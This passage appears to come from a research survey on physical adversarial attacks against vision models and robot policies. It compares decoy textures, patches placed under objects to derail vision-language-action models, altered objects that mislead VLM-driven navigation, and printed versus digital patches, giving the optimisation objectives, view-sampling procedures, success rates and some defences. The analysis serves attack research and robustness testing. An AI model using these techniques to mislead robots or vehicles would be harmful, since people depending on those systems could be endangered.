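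Distance needs separate treatment because fine details that matter up close are invisible from far away. The robot starts between 25 and 80 cm from the bottle. The program begins with mostly distant starts and moves closer in five stages. If its sampling distribution covers the whole range, the average starting distance falls from about 72 cm to 33 cm. Broad areas of colour form early, and later stages add detail.

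The order of distances made a moderate difference. The robot went to the bottle in 80% of runs when the program worked from far to near, 74% when it mixed all distances, and 67% when it worked from near to far, which blurred the early details. Even the best texture was less reliable at short range, luring the robot in 97% of runs that started 69 to 80 cm away but 62% of those that started within 36 cm.

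### Flat patches and solid objects

For comparison, Lee and colleagues optimised a pattern on the top of a thin slab, using the same loss and renderer. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot went to the decoy, by viewing angle. At 0 degrees, the camera faces the slab's top.

| Decoy | 0–10° | 10–20° | 20–30° | 30–40° | 40–50° | 50–60° | 60–70° | 70–90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
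| Flat patch | 73 | 61 | 55 | 46 | 31 | 27 | 15 | 11 |
| Solid object | 78 | 74 | 62 | 64 | 60 | 51 | 40 | 34 |

The patch's success rate falls faster than its visible area as the viewing angle increases. At 45 degrees, the patch still covers about 71% of the pixels it would cover face on, but its success rate is only 42% of the rate at the smallest angles. Squeezing the pattern in one direction probably reduces the success rate beyond what the loss of area would cause. The solid object is more consistent than the patch, but it also loses more than half of its effect, so it does not work equally well from every side.

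The slab's pose weakens the patch somewhat, because a camera low to the table sees the pattern nearly edge-on. An upright board facing the robot would avoid this problem. The comparison therefore shows the limits of a flat pattern in one pose, and a search over poses might recover some of the patch's lost effectiveness.

*Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with vision-language-action models. It put the texture on the object the robot has to pick up, so the camera has to see it. A flat patch made the robot fail every time in the original view, but only 67% of the time when the camera angle changed and 63% when the object turned. The texture made the robot fail between 81% and 88% of the time across all three conditions.

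On a real arm with shifted objects, the texture caused failure in about 67% of trials. The flat patch caused failure in 41% to 51%, or 50% to 57% when Chen and colleagues optimised it with EOT. To test whether any unusual colour would have the same effect, they also painted the object a plain colour. This raised OpenVLA's failure rate by at most 9 points in any group of tasks, while the optimised texture raised the average failure rate by 64 points. JPEG compression and other simple image filters barely reduced the texture's effect.

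### Other networks and a real robot

Lee and colleagues tested the finished bottle on policies built around other image networks. It lured the robot in 79% of runs on the original ResNet18 policy, 71% on ResNet34, 60% on VGG16 and 57% on Inception-v3. All four networks are classifiers from the mid-2010s, and each policy performs the same simple reaching task, so these results provide little evidence about whether the bottle would mislead the large models that now control robots.

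The physical trials used a Fetch robot with a camera on its wrist and two printed decoys, a cube and a cylinder. Each decoy had 30 trials in each of two settings, covering five starting gripper positions and six decoy poses. The robot counted as lured if the gripper came within 10 cm of the decoy and was closer to it than to anything else.

| Setting and decoy | Lured in simulation (%) | Lured on the real robot (%) |
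|---|---|---|
| Soup can as target, cube | 72 | 60 |
| Soup can as target, cylinder | 76 | 73 |
| Cube as target, cube | 73 | 50 |
| Cube as target, cylinder | 75 | 53 |

Lee and colleagues call the loss slight, which is accurate for the cylinder in the first setting but not for the drops of 22 and 23 points in the second. With 30 trials, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points, so the ranking of the two shapes is uncertain. The overall result is clear, since the robot approached the wrong object in 71 of 120 trials.

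Covering 40% to 70% of the decoy lowered the rate to 43% in the first setting and 37% in the second. Apparently, a pattern spread over a whole surface can still work when much of it is hidden. Moving the decoy during the task gave similar rates, 47% and 40%. Steady dim or bright light had little effect, with rates between 47% and 57%, but when a monitor cast changing light, the rates fell to 37% and 33%.

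### Choosing views around a target in a room

A robot that searches a house may come upon an object from any side, and the attacker doesn't know which. Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*, attacked a simulated robot that has to find a given kind of object, such as a television. They placed a patch on the object by hand and optimised its colours, with white-box access, so that the robot's object detector would miss it. The program chooses its camera views as follows:

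1. Place N virtual cameras at equal spacing on a circle around the object, all facing it. Camera i stands at (c_x + r · cos(2πi/N), c_y, c_z + r · sin(2πi/N)), where c is the object's centre and r the radius.
2. Repeat this for several radii.
3. Run the detector on each view without the patch, and keep the views in which its confidence exceeds 0.5.

The filter saves effort, because you can't tell whether the patch is working from a view where the detector already misses the object. But all the cameras are level with the object's centre, so the optimisation includes no views from above or below.

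In test views from around a television, the detector missed the television 19% of the time without a patch. A patch optimised for one view raised this to 74%, and one optimised for 20 views raised it to 89%. Also optimising the patch's transparency, which was meant to make it less noticeable, raised it to 98%. Chen and colleagues describe the test as 100 unseen views, but the percentages are all multiples of 1/121, so the test may have included the 20 views used in the optimisation. Even if the patch had worked in all 20, excluding them would lower the 89% only to 87%.

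The robot did much better than these figures suggest. Averaged over six kinds of object, its success rate fell from 95% to 72%. For the television it fell from 100% to 60%, and for a bed it didn't fall. A searching robot can succeed if it recognises the object once. If the detector missed the television in 98% of views and the views were independent, a robot with the television in view for 50 frames would still have a 64% chance of detecting it at least once. Neighbouring frames are far from independent, but the calculation shows why hiding an object from a robot is harder than luring the robot to a decoy, where each mistake brings it closer.

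The averages for individual objects are also rough. Chen and colleagues report running 100 test episodes for each kind of object, but the rates for the plant and the toilet are multiples of 1/16, so they may come from as few as 16 runs. They did not test a printed patch or ask people to rate how noticeable the patch is.

### Giving some views more weight

Xie, He and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting Vision-Language Model-Driven Navigation Services via Adversarial Object Fusion*, attacked robots that build a map of a house and label it with a model that connects images and text. Their method, AdvOF, alters an object so that the robot labels it as something else. It doesn't discard weak views but gives each view v a weight:

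w_v = ( s_v + N_v/N ) / Σ_u ( s_u + N_u/N )

The score s_v is a detector's confidence that the object is there, and N_v/N is the share of pixels the object covers. Suppose a close view has a confidence of 0.8 and a pixel share of 0.3, and a distant view has a confidence of 0.4 and a pixel share of 0.02. The sums are 1.1 and 0.42, so the close view gets 72% of the weight.

AdvOF then works through the views one at a time. After each change, it checks how the object looks from the previous view. If the appearance or the loss there has changed too much, it rejects the change and tries again with a lower weight or a smaller limit on the alteration. This keeps changes made for one view from undoing those made for the view just before it, although a series of small changes could still undo the work on a much earlier view.

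In one example, the robot's model went from correctly labelling a chair, with a score of 0.44, to calling it a table, with a score of 0.81. A patch optimised separately for each image lowered the chair's score to 0.13 but didn't work from new viewpoints. AdvOF's effect fell by at most 25% when Xie and colleagues changed the image encoder. When they moved to a different robot system, it fell much further, to about the level older attacks reach with white-box access. All the tests were simulations in which a program edited the image data of recorded scenes.

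Chen's filter and AdvOF's weights both favour views in which the object is easy to recognise, which aren't necessarily the views a robot will have. Lee and colleagues come closer to the general objective's average because their program records views from the robot's own runs. Navigation researchers could do the same by sampling views from recorded searches of the house. *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks* (2024) goes part of the way by testing its altered objects under different instructions and navigation histories.

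### One patch with a fixed place

Eva-VLA keeps a picture fixed and searches for where to put it on the table. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead sets the position by a rule and optimises only the patch's colours, which amount to 7,500 numbers. The rule places the 25 cm square patch flat on the table, beneath the first movable object that the instruction names.

Liu and colleagues had white-box access to one robot model, FastWAM. They compare its internal values just before it outputs a movement, with the patch (H_p) and without it (H_c), and solve:

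maximise over p:  E [ 1 − cos( H_p, H_c ) ]

The average covers ten tasks, recorded moments from each, and random changes to the patch's angle, brightness and contrast. The robot has a fixed camera and a wrist camera, and the program draws the same patch in both views in the correct perspective, leaving out any part that an object hides. The objective doesn't specify a particular wrong movement, so one patch can be used for tasks that require different movements.

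The table gives the percentage of tasks the robots completed, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. "Best other place" is the most damaging of three fixed positions on the tabletop.

| Robot model | No patch | Random colours under the object | Optimised patch, best other place | Optimised patch under the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5 | 62.3 | 73.3 | 32.5 |
| LaWAM | 99.0 | 92.3 | 81.3 | 36.8 |
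| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 86.0 | 74.8 | 38.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3 | 87.5 | 78.0 | 50.0 |
| π0 | 93.0 | 76.3 | 50.5 | 26.0 |

The patch transfers well between models. It harmed π0, which was not used in the optimisation, more than FastWAM. But the effect varied by task. On Cosmos Policy, success fell from 100% to 7% in the Object group of LIBERO tasks but only to 74% in the Spatial group.

The result depends on both the colours and the place. On LaWAM, the optimised patch caused a 62-point drop under the object and an 18-point drop elsewhere, while random colours under the object caused a 7-point drop. Part of the difference between places may come from the training, because the program optimised the colours only for a patch under an object. A fairer test would optimise a new patch for each of the other places.

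The rule also lets the attacker choose which object the robot fails to handle. In six tasks with two movable objects, Liu and colleagues moved the same patch from beneath the first object to beneath the second. The robots then completed 7 of 300 runs, and in 90% of the failed runs they had already handled the first object correctly. Liu and colleagues report that printed patches also disrupted a real robot, but the main paper gives no failure rates for it.

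A flat patch seems to succeed here, despite its weakness at oblique angles, because the robot has to bring its camera towards the object to look at it and reach for it, often from above. Lee and colleagues' loss has a similar effect by drawing the camera towards the decoy.

### A better pose or a better pattern

An attacker can compensate for a moving camera by finding a good pose for the object or by making an object that works in many poses. These studies mostly take the second approach. In Lee and colleagues' results, a flat patch seen within 10 degrees of face-on lured the robot in 73% of runs, while the solid object averaged 58% over all angles. The simpler patch would therefore work better if the attacker could control the viewing angle, but that angle depends largely on how the robot moves.

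An object that works in many poses also doesn't have to be placed as precisely. Moving each piece of cardboard beside the parked Tesla by 10 cm made some of Lou and colleagues' attacks fail, whereas the decoys for the Fetch robot worked in most trials across six poses. However, the attacker needs white-box access to at least one similar model and an object with a custom-made surface, while a pose search can work with black-box access and an ordinary cup.

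The mustard bottle would also look suspicious for a different reason than a fire truck on its side, because its colours are strange rather than its pose. Lee and colleagues put no limit on how far the texture may depart from a real label, while AdvOF lets each colour value change by at most about an eighth of its range. None of these studies asked people whether they would notice the object.

The two approaches could also be combined. The solid object's success rate still ranged from 34% to 78% depending on the angle, so a pose search has plenty of room to raise it. Running a search on the finished bottle and scoring each pose over the robot's whole approach would show how much it helps.

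## The same patch as an image edit and as a printed object

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) points out that most research on adversarial patches measures success mainly on digital images, with only small, qualitative tests in the real world. A patch that software inserts into an image has not been printed or photographed, and sometimes has not been adjusted for perspective, so its success rate can be a poor guide to how well the printed object would work.

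### Many small changes or six large ones

Image classifiers commonly take a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. A pixel perturbation may change all of them slightly, while a placement attack changes at most six numbers, which describe the object's position and orientation, but may change each of them a lot. A printed patch falls between the two in how many numbers it can change.

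| | Pixel perturbation | Printed patch in a fixed place | Pose of an ordinary object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknowns | 150,528 | Usually thousands of colour values | Up to 6 |
| Usual limits | About 3% of the brightness range per value | Size and printable colours | Support, free space and what looks normal |
| Queries to estimate the effect of every unknown once | 150,529 | Thousands | 7 |
| What the attacker must reach | The image, after the camera takes it | The object's surface | The scene |
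| What happens in the next frame | The attacker has to edit again | The pattern stays but looks different | The object stays but looks different |

Tiny changes to pixels work because their effects add up across the whole image. Suppose each of the image's 150,528 values affects the model's error by the same amount, g per unit of brightness. If the attacker moves every value by 0.031 in the harmful direction, the total effect is 150,528 × 0.031 × g, or about 4,670g. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical total is √150,528 × 0.031 × g, or about 12g. Knowing the right directions makes the change almost 400 times as effective, so a pixel attacker depends heavily on gradients, or on enough queries to estimate them.

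Random poses often mislead a classifier, but gradient methods can't reliably find the worst poses, although they work well for pixel changes. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) found both results even for flat images that a program only rotates and shifts.

An attacker who can only shift and rotate an image has three unknowns, few enough to search with a grid. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) uses five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, which gives 775 versions of each image. A grid with about ten times as many versions lowered the models' accuracy only slightly further. The full pose of a physical object has three more unknowns, which creates far too many combinations for such a grid.

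An attacker who edits pixels needs access to the image, however much they know about the model. Someone who can put an object in front of the camera doesn't need that access, as Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) note in *APRICOT*. They may still need a copy of the model, or a similar one, to prepare the object.

In the survey *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Wang and colleagues adapt the definition of a pixel attack to physical objects. Besides loosening the limit on what people may notice, they add two steps between the attacker's design δ and the image that the model receives:

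x_adv = x + R( M(δ), c )

Here x is the clean image, M stands for making the object, and R stands for photographing it under conditions c, such as the light and the viewing angle. Both steps lose detail. An attacker who only turns an ordinary chair skips M, because there is nothing to print, but the chair still has to mislead the model after R.

### The price of one pattern for every view

An attacker with lasting access to the pixels of a video stream can fit a new perturbation to every frame, whereas a physical object has to work unchanged in all of them. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured how much this requirement weakens an attack. They designed a two-metre sticker for vehicle roofs to mislead a model that marks which pixels in overhead drone images belong to a vehicle. The table gives results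 for 24 simulated frames.

| Sticker | Attack success rate (%) | Vehicle pixels lost outside the sticker (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One for all vehicles, printable | 42 | 3 |
| One for all vehicles, any pattern | 58 | 6.5 |
| A new one for each frame, printable | 100 | 26 |
| A new one for each frame, any pattern | 100 | 47 |

Dropping the printing constraints raises the success rate by 17 points, while fitting a new pattern to each frame raises it by at least 42. Having to use one pattern for every view therefore limits the attack more than the printing constraints do. Shrestha and colleagues treat the last two rows as an upper bound because nobody can swap a sticker between frames, but an attacker who edits the video stream can change the patch in every frame. Pictures in which a small digital patch makes a model miss a whole vehicle may come from such per-frame attacks, and a sticker on a real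 roof shouldn't be expected to work as well.

The limits on the pattern can still be severe. In another test, Shrestha and colleagues required a 1.2-metre sticker to use printable colours, avoid fine detail and stay close to an ordinary design. This cut the number of free values from 196,608 to 378, and the success rate fell from 4.2% to 0.1%. The small sticker hardly worked even without the limits, so the test gives little idea of how much they would weaken a strong attack.

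### Building a patch into a real scene

A fair comparison needs the same patch in both forms, seen from the same camera positions. *AdvScene* makes this possible by rebuilding a real place from photographs with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a very large number of soft, semi-transparent blobs. Each blob has a centre, a stretched shape, an opacity and a colour. To draw a view, the program projects the blobs into the image and blends them from front to back:

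colour = Σ_i c_i · α_i · Π_{j<i} (1 − α_j)

Here c_i is the colour of blob i and α_i is its opacity at the pixel. The product is the share of light that the blobs in front of blob i let through. If a red blob with opacity 0.6 is in front of a blue one with opacity 0.5, the pixel is 60% red and 20% blue, and the remaining 20% comes from whatever is behind them. The program adjusts the blobs until its drawings match the photographs, and can then draw the scene from new positions.

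The patch comes from an existing attack, which optimises it for a single picture called the anchor view. One picture doesn't determine depth, so a pattern floating in front of a road sign can look just like one stuck to it, until the camera moves. *AdvScene* attaches the pattern to the surface as follows:

1. Find the existing blobs that form the visible surface under the patch. Allow their colour and opacity to change, but not their position or shape.
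2. Fit a plane to the nearest points in that area and add many new blobs on it, which can hold finer detail.
3. Adjust both sets of blobs until the anchor view matches the attacked picture inside the patch and the clean scene everywhere else.
4. Draw the scene from other positions and penalise any change outside the area that the patch should cover.
5. After each adjustment, pull back any new blob that has drifted too far along the surface or away from it.

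The new blobs make the pattern sharper but the geometry less accurate. Without them, the colour error inside the patch rose from 0.127 to 0.333, but the depth error in other views fell from 0.124 to 0.046.

The finished scene lets a program map the patch's operational envelope:

E = { v ∈ V : S(v) = 1 }

V is the set of viewing conditions under study, and S(v) is 1 if the attack succeeds under condition v and 0 otherwise. Each condition consists of nine numbers: three for the camera's position relative to the object, three for the direction the camera points, and three for the zoom and the position of the image centre.

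### Print, rebuilt scene and overlay

The researchers tested the method on seven objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. For each object, they optimised a patch to make a classifier give a chosen wrong label, then printed the patch and attached it. They took roughly 300 pictures per object. For each photograph of the printed patch, they estimated the camera's pose and rendered the same view in two ways. The first rendering included the patch as part of the scene. The second was an image overlay: a program reshaped the flat pattern to suit the view and pasted it onto a rendering of the scene without the patch.

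The table gives attack success rates in percent. An angle of 0 degrees is face on.

| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Rebuilt scene | Image overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57 | 58.55 | 50.02 |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22 | 31.71 | 57.66 |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.19 | 0.00 | 59.85 |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71 | 63.74 | 44.47 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96 | 53.40 | 47.19 |
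| 1–3 m | 45° or more | 66.89 | 61.63 | 55.60 |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.70 | 42.17 | 13.89 |
| 3 m or more | 15–45° | 20.24 | 34.79 | 8.33 |
| All views | All angles | 45.26 | 45.96 | 51.72 |

The overlay's overall rate is only 6.5 points too high because large errors cancel. Overlays did worse than the printed patch in six of the eight groups and much better in the other two. The average absolute error per group is 19 points for the overlay and 6 for the rebuilt scene. In this experiment, the overlays exaggerated the threat close up and from the side and understated it almost everywhere else, so digital tests don't always exaggerate the threat.

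The largest error is in close views at 45 degrees or more, where overlays succeeded 60% of the time and printed patches almost never did. *AdvScene* attributes this to the overlay looking too much like a patch seen face on. That can't be the whole explanation, because printed patches at the same angles succeeded in 67% of views between 1 and 3 m, slightly more often than face on. Perhaps most of the photographs in the two groups show different objects, but the published results aren't broken down by object. The experiment shows that an overlay can suggest a threat where the printed patch poses none, but not that a steep angle always defeats a printed patch.

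The rebuilt scene is much less accurate beyond 3 m, where it overestimates success by 15 to 17 points. The object covers few pixels at that distance, so small errors in the rebuilt surface or the estimated camera pose matter more.

*AdvScene* summarises the overall match as 99.30% consistency, which is 100% minus the difference between the two success rates. This does not show how often the results agree on individual views, since success rates of 45.26% and 45.96% are compatible with agreement on anywhere from 9% to 99% of them. If the two sets of results were unrelated, they could have the same consistency and agree on only about half the views. The breakdown by distance and angle makes it much less likely that the overall rates match by coincidence. The researchers could measure agreement directly by comparing the matched pairs they already have.

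### Where a fixed patch keeps working

The researchers then used 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of pictures taken from all around everyday objects, and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs from a Waymo dataset. Starting from the anchor view, the program changes one of the nine viewing conditions at a time. It tries 91 values of each condition, with three noisy versions of every value, for 2,457 views per scene.

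A model can also fail in a difficult view when there is no patch. For attacks that aim at any error, or at hiding an object from a detector, the researchers therefore subtract the failure rate without the patch:

attack gain = failure rate with the patch − failure rate without it

On CO3D, patches meant to produce a chosen wrong label worked mainly near the anchor view, and their success dropped sharply as the camera moved. Patches meant only to cause some error, or to hide the object, worked over a wider range of views. Rolling the camera mattered less than other movements because it leaves the patch's size and shape in the image almost unchanged. Larger patches succeeded more often, but patches of every size failed at long distances and steep angles.

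The patches' effectiveness also depended on the scene. A targeted patch optimised for one book worked hardly better than no patch on a book in another scene. An attacker who wants a specific wrong label may therefore have to prepare a new patch for each scene, as with many of the pose searches.

In the driving scenes, the envelopes are one-sided. A car passes a roadside sign on one side and sees it at a slant, so the anchor view is slanted too. Suppose the camera sees the sign 30 degrees from face on. Moving 20 degrees one way reduces the angle to 10 degrees and makes the patch look 14% wider, while moving 20 degrees the other way increases it to 50 degrees and makes the patch look 26% narrower. "Works within 20 degrees" would therefore be wrong for one direction. The envelope also depends on the model, since the two detectors tested, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, responded differently to the same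 changes of view.

The driving results are less certain than those for everyday objects. The rebuilt scenes matched the printed patches well only within 3 m, and a car's camera rarely gets that close to a roadside sign. The match may hold at longer distances for a road sign, because a sign is larger than a book and the number of pixels probably matters more than the distance in metres, but the Waymo scenes had no printed patches to check this. The comparison with printed patches also used a classifier, whereas the driving test used detectors.

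Changing one condition at a time also tests nine lines through the anchor view, not the whole region around it. As a camera moves along a continuous path, its distance, its angle and the sign's place in the image change together. A patch that misleads the model under each change separately may not do so under all three at once.

### Why geometric EOT helps most

*AdvScene* also compares ways of making the patch, and only EOT enlarged the envelope substantially. Without EOT, the patches had almost no effect away from the anchor view. With EOT, sampling turns of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5% helped a little. Sampling turns of up to 20 degrees and sizes from 0.7 to 1.25 times the original helped a lot. Widening the ranges to 30 degrees and 0.6 to 1.4 times the original brought no consistent further gain.

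By the size formula, sizes from 0.7 to 1.25 times the original correspond to distances from 1.43 down to 0.8 times the original. A 5% change in size corresponds to only about a 5% change in distance, so the weakest version would prepare a patch for very little camera movement. The stronger versions also sampled more views per step and wider ranges of brightness, so this test alone can't show which change helped.

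A second test tried the components of EOT separately. Patches made with only geometric changes (cropping, turning, shifting, resizing and changing the perspective) did nearly as well as full EOT patches across viewing angles, though the full EOT patches worked over a wider range of distances. Patches made with blur, noise and image compression almost never worked, nor did those made with a simulated loss of camera resolution.

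Geometry probably matters most because a moving camera moves every part of the pattern in the image. If a patch is 100 pixels wide, a 10-degree turn shifts its corners by about 12 pixels, and shrinking it to 0.7 times its size moves its edges by 15. A pattern tuned to one view can depend on details being in exact positions, which these shifts change. Sampling geometric changes favours features that still work after they move, while sampling only blur does not, because blur softens details without moving them.

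Three common penalties made little difference to the envelope. One favours printable colours, another favours smooth patterns and the third limits the pattern's overall strength. An attacker can apparently tone a patch down without making it much less effective. But the test used patches drawn by the program, not printed ones, so it could measure how much the printability penalty weakens a patch and could not measure any benefit after printing.

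Shrestha and colleagues found that limiting a patch to printable colours can make it more or less effective, depending on the model. They measured the colours one printer could reproduce and compared a patch in those colours with one in an evenly spaced digital palette. The printer's colours raised the success rate by 12 points on one model and lowered it by 12 on another.

A smoothness penalty can matter more than it did in *AdvScene*. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, optimised strips around a car to lower a detector's confidence that the car was there. In digital tests, the strips lowered that confidence by 33% without a smoothness penalty, by about 80% with a moderate one and by 47% with the strongest.

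Woo and Lee also conclude that adding simulated rain, snow and fog to EOT doesn't help, but their results depend on the measure. For a patch on the car's roof, adding weather reduced the average drop in confidence from 73% to 54%. But it made the patch more harmful by mean average precision (mAP), a standard accuracy score for detectors, which fell from 56.2% on clean images to 6.0% without weather and 4.1% with it. The two measures also conflict for the other two placements.

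### Two earlier benchmarks

The benchmarks APRICOT (2019) and REAP (2022) had already tested patches under more realistic conditions. The detectors they tested are now old, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest, but the comparisons are still useful.

Braunegg and colleagues used EOT to optimise 60 patches, each meant to make a detector report an object that wasn't there, such as an apple or a suitcase. For APRICOT, 20 volunteers took 1,011 photographs of the printed patches in public places. Braunegg and colleagues also pasted the patches into digital pictures. The table shows how often, as a percentage, the detector reported the chosen object when the attack and the test used the same detector. Small patches cover less than 10% of the picture.

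| Detector | Digital, all sizes | Printed, all sizes | Digital, small | Printed, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50 | 17 | 7 | 15 |
| SSD | 23 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| RetinaNet | 39 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The drop from digital to printed is much less dramatic when we compare patches of similar size. The digital patches covered 5% to 25% of the picture, while the printed ones typically covered about 2%, and 94% of the photographs showed a small patch. Small digital patches rarely worked either, and on Faster R-CNN the printed ones did better. Printing and photographing did weaken the patches, though. Small digital patches caused some kind of false detection 53% to 80% of the time, compared with 14% to 41% for small printed ones.

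Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, took a middle course and drew patches onto 14,651 real road signs in street photographs. Their program works out the perspective of each sign from its outline, then adjusts the patch to the light:

P′ = α · P + β

P is the digital patch, α sets its contrast and β its brightness. The program estimates both from the colours of the sign itself.

Drawing the patch realistically made the attack much weaker. A 10-inch (25 cm) square patch misled Faster R-CNN on 39% of the real signs, compared with 73% when the researchers used one artificial sign on different backgrounds. The rates were 39% and 89% for a second detector and 28% and 57% for a third. The artificial test also didn't reliably show which kinds of sign were easiest to attack. By comparison, Hingun and colleagues cite a study in which nearly invisible pixel perturbations, each shared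 by a whole class of images, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Lighting had a greater effect than perspective in REAP. Leaving out the lighting adjustment raised the attack success rate by 14 points on one detector and 23 on another. The two studies varied different things, which may explain the apparent conflict with *AdvScene*, where geometry was important. REAP keeps the viewpoint of each original photograph and changes only how the program draws the patch. *AdvScene* moves the camera around the patch but keeps the lighting fixed. Each study may therefore understate the effect of the factor it held fixed.

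REAP's patches are still image edits. Hingun and colleagues compared the patches' position and colours with those in 44 photographs of printed patches on 11 real signs, but did not compare attack success.

### What carries over to a printed object

Size and angle have roughly the same effects on digital and printed patches. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, photographed printed patches at different sizes and angles in a controlled indoor scene and reproduced each change digitally. In both forms, larger patches worked better, and a patch still worked when turned up to about 40 degrees about two axes but only 20 about the third. The digital patches were more effective throughout.

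Digital tests poorly predict how a printed patch performs when colour and lighting change. When Schack and colleagues changed the colour of the room's lighting, the detector's mAP with the printed patch was 0.40. With a digital colour change fitted to match the photograph as closely as possible, the mAP was 0.14, so the digital test greatly overstated the attack's harm. Strong light that overexposed the image also stopped the printed patch from working, but digital brightening did not. A search that only moves an object through a rendered scene may therefore rank poses correctly under one light and wrongly under another.

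It is less clear whether the placement that works best digitally also works best in print. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, strips around the car lowered the detector's confidence by 86%, compared with 73% for a patch on the roof. In the printed tests on a side street, the roof patch was more effective. It cut confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level, while the strips cut it only to 43% for one car and 75% for another. Woo and Lee suggest this is because a roof patch moves with the car, whereas strips on the ground depend on exact distances. The choice of measure may also partly explain the reversal, since by mAP the roof patch was already more harmful than the strips in the digital tests.

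A random pattern on the roof also lowered mAP from 56% to 20%, which is most of the drop that the optimised pattern caused. Shrestha and colleagues found that between half and nine tenths of their stickers' success against detectors came simply from the presence of an object of that size. Studies of optimised patterns need to subtract this effect, but it may account for all of an attack's success when the attack uses an ordinary object in a chosen pose.

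Shrestha and colleagues also tried a printed sticker on two model cars and had no successes in 21 trials at simulated heights within their range. If the trials were independent, the true success rate would be below 1 − 0.05^(1/21), or 13.3%, with 95% confidence. The simulated rate was 12.1%, so the experiment can't rule out that the printed sticker works as well as the simulated one. The trials came from only seven camera poses, each under three kinds of light. If the three trials in a pose tend to have the same result, there are effectively closer to seven independent trials, and the limit rises toward 35%.

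Patches don't always lose much of their effectiveness when printed. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its patches kept high success rates after printing and in real scenes. Printed instructions depend less on fine detail than optimised patterns do, but the model still needs enough pixels to read them.

Several defences work against both digital and printed patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that two filters that remove patches from digital images also removed printed ones. A third, PAD, did well on digital images but mistook people for patches in photographs. In REAP, adversarial training lowered the attack success rate on Faster R-CNN from 39% to 5%, or to 16% when the attacker optimised a patch for each individual sign. It also lowered the detectors' mAP on clean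 images by about 5 points.

Braunegg and colleagues trained a detector on digital examples of the patches, and it found the printed ones with an average precision of 94%. A detector trained on squares and circles of random noise did just as well, so the first detector probably recognised bright, busy shapes and not the attack. An ordinary bin or bench in a misleading pose has no such pattern for these filters and detectors to find.

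## Fixed attacks tested along camera paths: ALLUDE

*AdvScene* changed one viewing condition at a time to map the range of conditions in which fixed patches work. *ALLUDE*, a system released in July 2026 by Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, tested attacks along whole camera paths in simulation. The attacker changes the colours on the object's surface but doesn't search for a pose. The object stays where it is while the camera follows one of five paths.

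### Putting the pattern into the scene

Game engines such as Unreal Engine can render realistic streets with shadows and weather, but like most robot simulators, they can't supply the gradients needed to optimise a texture. Many researchers have worked around this by rendering the scene with a plain green area on the object, locating the area's corners in each frame and pasting the pattern there.

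Phute and colleagues describe two errors caused by pasting. If the pattern's corners are off by a couple of pixels, and by different amounts in each frame, the pattern changes shape as the camera moves, which a printed pattern wouldn't do. The pasted pattern also keeps its own brightness when the object is in shade or fog, so a pattern that works when pasted can fail when it is part of the scene. They expect pasting to overstate an attack's strength, though *AdvScene*'s comparison with photographs found errors in both directions.

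ALLUDE extends a system that Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025) introduced in *UNDREAM*. Both join Unreal Engine to a differentiable renderer called Mitsuba, which supplies the gradients. ALLUDE works as follows:

1. Unreal Engine plays the scene and records the poses of the object and the camera in every frame.
2. A script converts these poses for Mitsuba, because the two programs use different axes and units.
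3. Mitsuba draws the object from the same camera poses.
4. The detector processes these drawings, and the program calculates how each colour in the texture affects the detector's error.
5. The program adjusts the colours and returns the texture to Unreal Engine, which renders the scene with the new texture on the object.

In the last step, light, rain and passing cars affect the pattern as they affect everything else. However, the gradients come from Mitsuba's simpler image. Mitsuba doesn't simulate complex weather, so it isn't clear how much the rain and fog influence the optimisation.

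### One hundred tests out of 5,400

ALLUDE has ten objects (each in its own scene), five camera paths, nine kinds of weather, four optimisation methods and three detectors, which makes 5,400 combinations. Phute and colleagues tested 100 of them, chosen by Latin hypercube sampling. This method divides each factor's range into 100 equal slices, one per sample, and uses them in a shuffled order. Each camera path therefore appears in 20 samples and each object in 10. Plain random sampling might have drawn one path 12 times and another 28 times.

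The method covers each factor evenly, but not the combinations of factors. With 50 pairs of object and path, for example, each pair gets two tests on average, which is too few to show whether a path that is hard for buses is easy for bicycles.

For each configuration, the program optimised a new texture and then tested it on the same path in the same weather. These 100 tests therefore measure how hard it is to make a texture for a known path, not how well a finished texture works on a new path.

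In 14 of the 100 configurations, the detector never found the object even without an attack, so a plain attack success rate would have been misleading. Phute and colleagues excluded these and scored the other 86 by mean average precision (mAP), which combines the share of the detector's boxes that are correct with the share of objects it finds. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together, so a box of the right size can be off to one side by a third of its width and still count. The score runs from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning a stronger attack.

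An attack succeeded if the score fell below 0.5, which happened in 40 of the 86 configurations (46.5%). The score dropped by at least 0.10 in 62 of the 86.

To compare the factors, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the chance of success from the five factors. They measured its fit with:

R² = 1 − log L / log L₀

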